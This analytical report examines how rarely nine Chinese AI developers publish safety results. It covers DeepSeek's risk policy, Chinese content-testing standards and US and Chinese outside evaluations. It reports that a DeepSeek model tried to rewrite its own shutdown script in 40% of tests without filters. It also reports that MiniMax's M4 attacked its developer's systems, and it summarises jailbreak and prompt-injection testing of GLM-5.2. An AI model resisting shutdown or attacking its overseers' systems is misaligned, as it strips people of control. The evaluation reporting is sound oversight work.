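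The coverage gives a cutoff date for releases but not for the document search. SemiAnalysis may have kept searching until it published on 8 October, which would have added about three weeks.

AsiaOne reported the independent tests of DeepSeek's latest model on 28 October, 43 days after the last release date. If DeepSeek had released that model before 15 September and published the findings itself, the delay would have been fairly typical for a later disclosure, but the findings would still have come too late for the count.

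The cutoff affects only results published after launch, and its effect on the total is probably small. Excluding the nine releases that had results at launch, 848 could have acquired a later result, and 16 of them (1.9%) are known to have done so. If 100 of the 857 releases came out too recently to have had a fair chance, about two of those would eventually get results at the same rate. That would raise the total from 31 to 33 and the percentage from 3.6% to 3.9%. Even if developers now published later results five times as often, the total would be about 40, or 4.7%.

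The effect could be much larger in a comparison between years. Results for 2025 models had at least eight months to appear, so the rate for 2026 could look worse even if developers had become quicker to publish. A fair comparison would count only results that appeared within a fixed period after launch, say 90 days, and leave out models younger than that.

The median delay of 42 days also covers only results that had been published by the time SemiAnalysis looked. A model released in June 2026 could contribute a delay of 30 days but not one of 200, because 200 days had not yet passed since its release. Long delays are therefore under-represented, and the median for all results that developers eventually publish is probably higher.

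### How press accounts mixed the two figures

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in December that only 3.6% of the releases "were accompanied by a published safety report from the developer". Only 1.1% had results published with the release; the 3.6% includes at least 16 models whose results came later. "Safety report" can also overstate what a developer published, since a single concrete finding was enough to qualify. Both slips make the companies look better than SemiAnalysis found, the first by a factor of more than three.

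Antipov separates the figures in the body of the article, but the line beneath the headline is less precise. It says that only nine releases received a public risk assessment before launch and that the rest did not wait. However, the nine include releases whose results were published on launch day, and a developer that published no assessment may have waited for an internal one.

The choice of figure affects Thorbecke's main argument that Chinese companies have recently begun to take safety more seriously. The column compares their latest disclosures with the 3.6%. That is the fairer baseline for an assessment published weeks after the model, because the 3.6% includes results published after launch. A document published with a new model should be compared with the 1.1%, which would make the improvement larger than the column suggests.

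## What each of the nine companies has published

SemiAnalysis found safety results for 11 of the 540 models that the four large technology groups released. China Economic Review gives totals of 31 results and 857 releases for all nine companies, so the five start-ups account for the other 20 results and 317 releases.

| Company | Releases with a safety result | All releases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
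| Alibaba | 7 | 238 | 2.9% |
| Baidu | 1 | 49 | 2.0% |
| ByteDance | 2 | 120 | 1.7% |
| Tencent | 1 | 133 | 0.8% |
| Four technology groups | 11 | 540 | 2.0% |
| Five start-ups | 20 | 317 | 6.3% |

The order of the four groups means little, because a single document could change it. A second result from Baidu would raise its share to 4.1% and put it ahead of Alibaba. The gap between the groups and the start-ups is more reliable, because the groups would have needed 34 results, three times as many as they had, to match the start-ups' 6.3%.

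Press accounts of the count do not divide the start-ups' 20 results by company, although they give some detail on Z.AI and DeepSeek.

### Why the start-ups have a higher rate

The average start-up published 4 results from about 63 releases, while the average group published 2.75 from 135. If each group had released as few models as the average start-up, and the groups had published the same 11 results, their rate would have been 4.3%. The number of releases therefore explains a little over half of the gap between the two rates.

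Alibaba raises the groups' rate, despite its long list of Qwen variants. The other three, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, together have 4 results from 302 releases (1.3%). They published fewer results each than the average start-up, so the length of their lists only partly explains their low rate.

The rest may come from what the companies sell. A large group builds many models for its own products, such as a search engine or a video editor, and has little reason to write a technical report on each. A start-up has to persuade outside developers to use its model, so it is more likely to write a report, which can include safety scores. Alibaba doesn't fit this explanation well, because it tries as hard as any company to attract outside developers and its rate is still only 2.9%.

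The companies' ages probably matter a little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun were all founded in 2023, so they released nothing in 2021 or 2022, when developers had few ready-made safety tests in Chinese. A shortage of money or staff cannot explain the gap, because the groups have far more of both.

One start-up could also account for much of the difference. Z.AI reportedly has a result for every year since 2022, which would make at least five. If it had about 14 of the 20, the other four start-ups would do no better than the groups. Nothing in the coverage suggests a number that high, but a single report that scores several models separately can add several results at once. The 6.3% is therefore weak evidence about any particular start-up, especially Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun.

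### Z.AI

Z.AI has the steadiest record of the nine companies, if the reports are correct that it published a result every year. It grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, and its early models came with academic papers. The first result is probably for GLM-130B, a 2022 model whose paper included tests for biased and toxic text.

Z.AI's one safety result a year is still a modest record, because the company releases several models a year and most of them probably have no published result.

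The company reportedly issued a capability evaluation note with GLM-5.3, which Antipov singled out as the model that came closest to having a cyber or biological evaluation. For an open-weight model, such a note is more useful than another toxicity score.

Thorbecke reports that Z.AI then released the weights in stages after security reviews. A company might, for example, offer the model through its own service first, then give the weights to selected partners, and finally publish them. Each stage gives the developer a chance to find a problem while it can still hold something back, which it can no longer do once the weights are public.

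The staged release would not change Z.AI's total, because GLM-5.3 already has a result in SemiAnalysis's count and a release can qualify only once. A security review also counts as a published finding only if the company reports what the reviewers found.

### DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek reportedly documented V3's safety when it released the model in December 2024, but did not do the same when it released R1, V3.1 or V4. It published detailed results for R1 later, in the *Nature* paper, which also gave safety scores for V3, according to tech360.tv. By then, DeepSeek's newest general model was V3.1, which had no published results.

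More recently, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to evaluate a version of V4 called V4-Pro-0813. Concordia AI published its report on 25 November, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article in the technology outlet 智东西. If "0813" is a release date, as the number in R1-0528 was, the report came out 104 days after the model.

The report contains concrete findings about one named version, V4-Pro-0813, but Concordia AI published it. If DeepSeek put the findings on its own website or the model's page, the version should count as a later disclosure. If DeepSeek only paid for the work, a strict reader could leave it out, though that would be harsh on a company that had invited an outsider to look for faults.

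### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December, eight days after that report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning dangers that could affect society on a large scale. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes it as an internal policy that sorts the company's unreleased models by risk level. The policy came too late to apply to the open-weight models DeepSeek had already released.

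DeepSeek's policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the business news outlet Yicai.

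For each kind of risk, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger enough. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may not tend to. They then estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, and record their uncertainty and how much the model would add to existing risk, alone and together with other models.

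DeepSeek approves its online service and its open weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company can add filters to a model on its own servers, but those filters do not come with the download. In Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and 12% with them. A single decision based on the 12% figure would therefore have underestimated the risk from the version that most outside developers run.

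DeepSeek next compares the model with open-weight models, which anyone can already download, and with the leading models, including closed ones that people can use only through their developers' services. The comparison puts the model at one of three levels.

| Level | How the model compares with the reference models | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety evaluation |
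| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading models | The committee's approval and a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

A red-line analysis assesses how close the model comes to a danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company refers to a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab for the categories of danger. At L2, it also prioritizes safeguards that still work after someone downloads the model, and considers releasing the weights in stages. 程 lists testing without the service's filters among the L2 conditions, while 刘 describes it as a requirement for every model that DeepSeek plans to release openly.

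The levels apply to each kind of risk separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could be at L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for biological harm. Presumably the strictest level would decide whether and how the weights were released, since a developer cannot publish a model's weights without its hacking capabilities. DeepSeek could still offer such a model online, where the company can monitor and block misuse.

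At L3, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis finds a margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that margin internally. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a report on a large Chinese news site.

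The ethics committee supervises all this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. Its members work for the company whose releases they judge, and some work on products that would be delayed if the committee refused a release.

Suppose, for example, that the strongest open-weight model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the leading closed models complete 80%. A new DeepSeek model that completes 70% is at L2. If a rival then publishes an open-weight model that completes 75%, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although it is as capable as before.

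DeepSeek can defend this by arguing that an attacker would download the rival's model instead. The argument is good when the new model adds nothing, but weaker if the new model is cheaper to run, easier to retrain, or lacks a strong protection that the rival's model has. If every developer follows the same rule, each cautious release at L2 also raises the standard that the next model has to exceed before anyone examines it more closely. The red lines are supposed to be a fixed limit, but DeepSeek checks them only from L2 upwards.

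The safety margin at L3 is the most important requirement and the hardest for outsiders to assess. 程 asks how DeepSeek will quantify it and whether the company will keep testing without filters. An internal record can make the people who write it more careful, but it can reassure others only if DeepSeek publishes it. 刘 also doubts that companies will reliably keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

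The policy itself would not count as a result for any DeepSeek model, but it could change the company's record because in it DeepSeek commits to publishing a model card, a short document describing the model, with every release of a general-purpose model. According to 程, DeepSeek will use the card or an accompanying technical report to confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, list the kinds of risk covered, summarise the test results (including any from outside evaluators) and explain the release decision.

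Under SemiAnalysis's rule, a card would count as a launch-time disclosure if that summary gave, for example, the model's success rate in a hacking test. If it said only that the model had passed, it would be a claim without figures. The promise may not cover specialised models, such as one that only reads scanned documents, so DeepSeek could comply fully and still have a rate below 100%.

R1 was one of the strongest open-weight models when DeepSeek released it in January 2025. Under the new policy, it would probably have reached L2 for at least one kind of risk. DeepSeek would then have had to test it without filters, get the committee's approval, and publish a summary of the results with the weights instead of 240 days later.

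### Moonshot and MiniMax

Moonshot and MiniMax have both held back dangerous abilities in their newest flagships, but they have described what they did in very different detail.

Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Thorbecke. A developer can do this by leaving hacking material out of the training data, or by later training the model to perform worse at hacking tasks or to refuse them. The choice matters for open weights because people who download the model can remove refusals more easily than they can restore missing knowledge.

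Moonshot's statement that it reduced these capabilities in K3.1 Pro would not count as a safety result, because it doesn't show how capable the model still is. Scores from before and after the change would count, and would be unusually informative because they would show both the danger Moonshot saw and how well the remedy worked. Without those scores, the statement belongs with the claims that have no figures.

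MiniMax has told the public more about M4, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model it launched in early December. Ma reports that MiniMax strengthened its security after M4 managed to attack the company's systems. This is a rare public example of a Chinese developer finding a dangerous ability and acting on it.

It is still unclear whether M4 counts under the rule. If MiniMax itself published the findings when it released the model, the case for counting them is stronger than the case against, because they are much more alarming than anything a company would publish just to look careful. The restrictions alone would not count.

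The restrictions also complicate any such count. Selected research institutions will get a fuller version of M4, so there will be at least two versions with different risks. A result for the fuller version shows the public what MiniMax was worried about, but only a separate test of the general version can show whether the restrictions work.

### Tencent

Tencent had the lowest rate of the four groups, with one result for 133 releases. It has since published the longest safety document among the new measures, an 81-page system card for Hy4 that includes evaluations of frontier risks by outside organisations. Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish such evaluations in a system card.

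Tencent (2026) released a preview of Hy4 with open weights on 28 August, early enough for SemiAnalysis to count it. The preview has 770 billion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. On 4 November, Tencent (2026) launched the finished Hy4 online and promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days". In the same press release, Tencent named cybersecurity and biological safety as the focus of its approach to open models.

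Tencent then released Hy4's weights and model card on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The licence lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially. Tencent also supplied resources for training the model further, which could help someone weaken its refusals.

凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) reports that the card covers Tencent's test methods, its results and the model's known risks, so Hy4 counts as having a model-specific result. The card appeared 16 days after the public could first use Hy4, so it is a later disclosure on the plainest reading of "launch". It appeared on the same day as the weights, so people could read about the model's risks before downloading it.

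That timing is less useful than it looks, because the preview had been available for download since August, 84 days before the card came out. The preview is the same size as the finished model and probably shares many of its abilities, so anyone who wanted a capable Tencent model without restrictions could already get one.

The card may also cover fewer releases than its length suggests. Tencent published a compressed version and a base model along with the standard version of Hy4, and had released a smaller open model, Hy4 flash, shortly before. Refusal tests on the standard version don't show how the base model would respond, because the base model lacks a chat assistant's training and may hardly refuse at all. If Tencent gave scores only for the standard version, the card adds one result to the company's total, and Hy4 flash adds a release without a result.

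According to 凤凰网, Tencent says the card continues its practice of disclosing safety evaluations when it releases models. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's count of one result in 133 releases. The practice may be very recent, and the one result may belong to another model in the Hy series. Tencent may also have published general statements that SemiAnalysis rejected, or documents that SemiAnalysis missed. A list of the earlier disclosures from Tencent would settle the matter.

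The outside evaluations are the most valuable part of the card, although Tencent chose the evaluators and decided what to publish. Because they appear in Tencent's own document, they clearly count as the developer's disclosure, unlike Concordia AI's separate report on V4-Pro.

Hy4 may also be an exception to SemiAnalysis's finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with public tests for cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Tencent stressed cyberattacks and biological risks in its press release. The term "frontier risks" usually includes loss of control too, but press accounts of the card do not mention specific tests for it.

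Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to reduce the risk of misuse. This is a sensible choice for an open-weight model, but it may also make the model less helpful to defenders, who use the same knowledge as attackers to find and repair flaws. The limit is a safeguard and would not count as a result unless Tencent also measured its effect.

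### Alibaba

Alibaba has seven results, the most of the four groups, but they cover less than 3% of its releases. Thorbecke reports that Alibaba introduced new guardrails (safeguards that restrict what a model will do) for its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Neither measure would add to its count of results.

Keeping the stronger version closed could do more to prevent misuse than publishing a test score, since Alibaba still controls the model. Safety may not be the only reason, though. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and would have less to sell if it gave away its best model. The decision alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

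Outsiders also depend more on the developer when a model is closed. Researchers can send it requests through Alibaba's service, but they cannot remove the filters and test the underlying model, as they can with open weights. A published result from Alibaba would therefore be more valuable for the closed version than for the open one.

Under SemiAnalysis's rule, Alibaba would count only if it reported how well the guardrails worked on a named model, for example by giving the share of harmful requests that got through. Alibaba has continued to release models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B, a smaller open model whose release was among TechNode's headlines for 4 December.

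### ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun

Neither Thorbecke nor Ma mentions a new safety measure by ByteDance, Baidu or StepFun, while the other six companies each appear in at least one of the two articles. This omission is weak evidence that the three did nothing, because both articles give examples and do not claim to be complete. No document known so far would improve the three companies' records in the count.

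ByteDance's count of 2 results for 120 releases is more striking because so many people use its products. The company mostly offers its Doubao models through its own apps and cloud service, where it can change the safeguards at any time. Being able to change them doesn't show a business customer how a particular version handles harmful requests.

ByteDance also makes video models and, according to TechNode, plans to release a new one, Seedance 3.0, in late December. Customers would learn very little about Seedance 3.0 from a test of written answers.

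Baidu has the fewest releases of the four groups, at 49. Ten of them are versions of ERNIE 4.5, whose weights Baidu opened in June 2025. Counting those ten as one release would change Baidu's record from 1 of 49 to 1 of 40, or 2.5%, so the variants do not explain its low rate.

The count provides less information about StepFun than about any other company. Any results StepFun has are included in the start-ups' total of 20. Z.AI's yearly results and DeepSeek's results for V3 and R1 would account for at least seven of those, leaving at most 13 for StepFun, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. StepFun therefore may not share the start-ups' better record.

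### What the new documents would do to the percentage

The measures since October would barely change SemiAnalysis's overall figure. Hy4 would almost certainly gain a result, and V4-Pro, M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro might each gain one on a generous reading of the rule. Counting all four would raise the total from 31 to 35.

The number of releases has also grown, probably by at least 30 between mid-September and early December, since the nine companies averaged between 12 and 13 a month over the whole period. With 35 results for about 890 releases, the rate would be 3.9%, compared with 3.6% before. This percentage gives a small Qwen variant the same weight as Hy4, so a real change in how the companies treat their most powerful models could barely affect it.

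A list of flagships would show the change better. Among the newest flagships of the six companies that announced measures, Hy4 has a full system card, GLM-5.3 has a capability note, and V4-Pro has a commissioned outside report. M4 has serious findings but no published scores. For Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's flagship, the coverage describes safeguards but gives no test results.

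## Whether missing results mean missing tests

A release may have no published result because the developer never tested the model, kept the results to itself, or gave them only to a regulator. SemiAnalysis worked from public documents, which look the same in all three cases.

Someone other than the developer may have published a result. In the spring of 2025, METR's results for R1 were public, but DeepSeek had published none of its own. SemiAnalysis counted only what developers disclosed, so a model that outsiders have tested thoroughly can still be one of the 813.

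The remedy for missing results depends on whether the company tested its model. A company that never did has to start testing, while one that has unpublished results can release them quickly. If a regulator already has those results, the government could require their publication without new tests.

### The argument from silence

Many readers of the count will assume that a company with good safety results would publish them because it would benefit from doing so. They will conclude that a company that published nothing has no good results, probably because it never ran the tests.

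Economists make a similar argument about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. The seller with the best result publishes it. Buyers then assume that the remaining sellers are worse, which gives the best of those a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst say nothing. The argument holds only if buyers care about the result, know the seller has one, and notice when it is missing, and if the seller loses little by publishing it. Several of these conditions are doubtful for Chinese AI models.

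The supposed gain depends on customers wanting safety results, and there is little sign that they do. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October. Over the following week it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, where programmers can choose among many companies' models, and it processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). These figures come from Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group that tested the model. AsiaOne reported the test results on 28 October, so programmers were already using the model heavily before they could read Fangcun's findings.

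Even a company that would benefit from publishing its test results may prefer to keep them secret. A thorough report on harmful answers has to describe the questions, and in China many of these concern forbidden political subjects. Competitors can use a report on hacking ability to judge how good the model is, and criminals can use it to choose which model to download.

Publishing can also create legal trouble. Under the Chinese national standard for public AI services, a model passes the main content test if at least 90% of its sampled answers are acceptable. A company that published a score of 92% would be admitting that 8% of the answers contained something the standard lists as a risk, such as incitement, discrimination or a breach of privacy. A cautious lawyer would advise against publishing even this passing score.

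Cost is a much weaker excuse, at least for important models. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations in about three weeks through DeepSeek's public interface, without money or free computing from the company. Any of the nine developers could afford to do the same for a flagship model, and writing up the results would take far less work than building the model. Cost better explains the missing results for the smallest Qwen3, since few customers would read a separate report on it.

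The last step of the argument, from no good results to no tests, is the weakest. A company that tested its model and disliked the results has a strong reason not to publish them. Missing results are therefore evidence of bad results as well as of missing tests, and bad results would be no more reassuring.

### How far a missing result should move a reader

The force of the argument depends mostly on how often a company that had results would keep them to itself. Let *t* be the reader's estimate, before looking for results, of the chance that the developer tested the model. Let *s* be the chance that a developer with results publishes nothing. A developer without results certainly publishes nothing, so after finding nothing the reader should revise the estimate to

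*t* × *s* / (*t* × *s* + 1 − *t*).

The table applies this formula to invented probabilities, which are not estimates for any real company.

| Chance that a developer with results publishes nothing | New estimate, starting from 80% | New estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79% | 49% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 29% | 9% |

A missing result is strong evidence that there was no test if companies nearly always publish their results, but very weak evidence if they nearly always keep them private. In that case, the reader should expect to find nothing whether or not there was a test.

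SemiAnalysis's own figure shows that the average release is close to the top row unless very few developers test at all. Only 3.6% of releases had a published result, so for a release picked at random, a missing result can lower the reader's estimate of the chance that it was tested by at most 3.6 percentage points, wherever the estimate started. About four of every 100 releases have results, so the proportion of tested models among the other 96 is close to the proportion among all 100.

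The count could still change a reader's initial estimate of how many releases were tested. If developers tested 80% of the 857 releases, they published results for only 4.5% of those they tested. If they tested 20%, they published results for 18%. A reader who doubts that companies would withhold results for more than 95% of the releases they test has reason to favor the lower testing rate. Someone who thinks secrecy is normal in the industry has no such reason, and SemiAnalysis's totals are equally consistent with both views.

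Readers could infer more from a missing result if the company usually published its results. None of the nine companies does so yet, though Z.AI comes closest. If DeepSeek spends a year keeping its new promise to publish model cards and then releases a general-purpose model without one, readers will have good reason to ask why.

### The tests Chinese law requires

Chinese law is a better starting point than guesswork for estimating whether unpublished tests were done, at least for public chatbots. In July 2023 the government issued its Interim Measures on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Article 17, which requires providers to register their models and pass a security assessment before deployment. Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise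 people, which in practice means almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public.

The measures do not explain how officials carry this out. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company usually begins with an algorithm registration, which is largely a formality and predates modern chatbots. If its product is open to the public, it then goes through a much more demanding filing for large models.

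For that filing, the company submits a report on its own safety assessment, its test questions, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data and its list of blocked keywords. It also creates test accounts so that the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, can try the model before the public does. Some lawyers said the regulator had outsourced this testing. If the testers are dissatisfied, the company trains the model further and tries again, sometimes several times.

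Scholars disagree on whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan has written that regulators withheld acceptance until the models satisfied them, which made registration work much like licensing. Bit Wise concludes that the regulator gets access before launch and can keep a product offline, which supports Sheehan's view. One of the lawyers said a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and reapply. The interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing, so the details may differ now.

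The technical requirements are much better documented. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration. It developed from a February 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which already set out requirements for companies assessing their own services. Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company all helped draft the new standard, so they almost certainly know how to test a model's answers.

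The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight violate what it calls socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing copyright, and seven violate other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

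An appendix describes how to test for them. The company builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly, and samples questions from each.

| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% of answers free of them |
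| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The largest question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, but only 20 on each of the other 14. That requires at least 850 questions on political content, other prohibited content and discrimination, and at least 280 on everything else. The company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

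A model cannot pass by refusing every question about politics. The bank of questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and heroes, and a model that refuses more than 15 of 300 such questions fails. The test does not establish whether a foreign historian would accept the answers as true.

The 90% mark is rather lenient, since a model could give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. But the questions are meant to cover risky subjects, so a model would presumably do much better with ordinary users. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. If companies follow that definition, the score describes the model without the filters around it. People who download open weights need that information but almost never see it.

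These tests mainly cover content. An answer that encouraged terrorism or endangered someone's health should count as a failure, but no question measures how much the model could help a capable attacker with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The standard's numerical thresholds measure what a model writes and when it refuses. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* overinterprets them when it cites them as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards". China has no binding rule that requires dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier models.

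A newer government project has much the same emphasis. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July to build a safety benchmark. The centre, which also helped draft the national standard, said that existing frameworks could not meet complex needs. Its benchmark will cover content safety, values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and 31 risks in five categories. The standard also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the two lists are probably the same.

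### What the public learns from a filing

The regulator collects much more than it publishes. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), which compares the Chinese and British systems, found that companies submit detailed technical information and evaluation results, while the public gets short summaries listing the company, product, purpose, algorithm type and filing number. The regulator publishes approved registrations in batches as Word documents.

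According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, including 133 in the previous two months. The total was 190 in August 2024. Another 955 apps and features had gone through a simpler local registration because they run on a model that someone else had already filed.

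An app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. A customer who sees the number can infer that some version of the service satisfied the regulator, but cannot learn its score, the test questions, or how many attempts it took. The regulator publishes only successful filings. The national standard requires a company to tell users about the limits of its service, the people and uses it suits, and the models behind it, but does not require the company to publish test results.

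Someone has very likely tested the answers of the flagship chatbots that the nine companies offer in China. These rules barred Baidu, for instance, from opening its ERNIE chatbot to the public without a security assessment. At least some of the models with blank entries in SemiAnalysis's list almost certainly have test results on file in a government office.

It is impossible to say how many of the releases SemiAnalysis counted are covered by a filing. A filing covers a service, while SemiAnalysis counted each model and version, so one filing may cover several releases or only one. Models released before July 2023 predate these rules. Others never became a public service in China because the developer offered them only as downloads or sold them to businesses, though Bit Wise heard that officials sometimes include business products too. The standard calls for the company to repeat the assessment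 in-house after an important update, so a snapshot such as R1-0528 might have test results that even the regulator hasn't seen.

The filing system also gives no reason to think that a company ran dangerous-capability evaluations. A reader might reasonably start out 95% confident that a company tested a flagship chatbot for prohibited content, but only 30% confident that it tested whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. These numbers are invented, but the second should be well below the first, so a missing result on biological risk is more worrying than one on prohibited content.

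### Anonymous results from a Chinese institute

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank with government ties, has tested more Chinese models than almost anyone. ChinAI reports that in July 2025 CAICT published safety ratings for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.AI's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. The tests appear to have measured how safely the models handle programming tasks.

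| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT anonymised most of the results in its November 2025 research report, so a business using one of the nine Qwen models could not easily tell whether it had picked a good one. But at least five of the nine must have been at medium or high risk, because 11 of the 15 models were, and only six of the 15 came from the other two companies.

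Other results in the report are harder to use. CAICT found that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose 200% when testers tried to provoke it. Customers can't act on this without the model's name, and nobody can judge how serious it is without the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 3% is much less alarming than one from 20% to 60%. CAICT and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group did name R1 in one result, reporting that 6% of its reasoning involved sensitive categories.

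CAICT was still publishing new results every quarter when ChinAI checked on the three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025. SuperCLUE's safety benchmark had last been updated in January 2024, and Flames in December 2023. But the scope of CAICT's tests varied. Its first round, in April 2024, included whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, while its update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up.

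In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register, so even a full list of named scores would probably make the industry look better than it is. Still, CAICT has shown that Chinese models undergo safety tests whose results are only partly public.

### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

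The US government's testing centre, CAISI, did name the model it tested. Besides the comparison of general ability, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers hacking ability, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against misuse. Z.AI had reported no results in any of these three areas when it released the model in June, so CAISI's report gives customers safety information that was missing at release.

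CAISI measured hacking ability with two sets of tasks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and scores how far the model gets towards exploiting them. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult puzzles from a security training site. A model with higher scores is more capable, and so potentially more dangerous.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
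|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It was well behind the strongest closed American models, but their developers can monitor and block users.

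GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of the thirty requests CAISI sent it with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. It refused none of CAISI's ten long practical tasks in exploiting software flaws, which had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Publicly known tricks for getting around its refusals had only moderate success.

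GLM-5.2 did best on hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, chose the most effective one for each situation, and never hijacked the model with any of them. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks CAISI developed specially, though not as long as the closed American models.

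GLM-5.2 makes it harder to infer poor safety from missing results. Z.AI published no results on whether the model resists hijacking or whether it answers too many questions about biology. A reader who inferred that it would do badly on both would have been right about biology but wrong about hijacking. Z.AI either had not tested the model's resistance to hijacking or had a good result and did not publish it.

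When comparing safeguards, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights on its own servers but tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on. That is fair to someone choosing between what each developer makes available, but it may understate the protection on Z.AI's own service, which CAISI did not test. CAISI may also be biased, because it is part of a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival. However, it reproduced two of Z.AI's own ability scores to check that it was running the model properly, and it praised the model's resistance to hijacking, which a hostile tester would be unlikely to do.

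### Two Chinese tests of DeepSeek

Two Chinese groups tested DeepSeek models this autumn. DeepSeek commissioned one of the tests, Concordia AI's evaluation of V4-Pro-0813, as 程 reported. Fangcun, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested V4.1 Flash-1017 without funding or private access from DeepSeek. It used the same public interface as any customer, according to AsiaOne.

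A commissioned tester can often look inside the system and may learn things outsiders cannot, but its client has some influence over what it tests. An independent group can publish what it likes but has to work from the outside. If the two find similar weaknesses, neither the client's influence nor the lack of inside access is likely to explain both findings.

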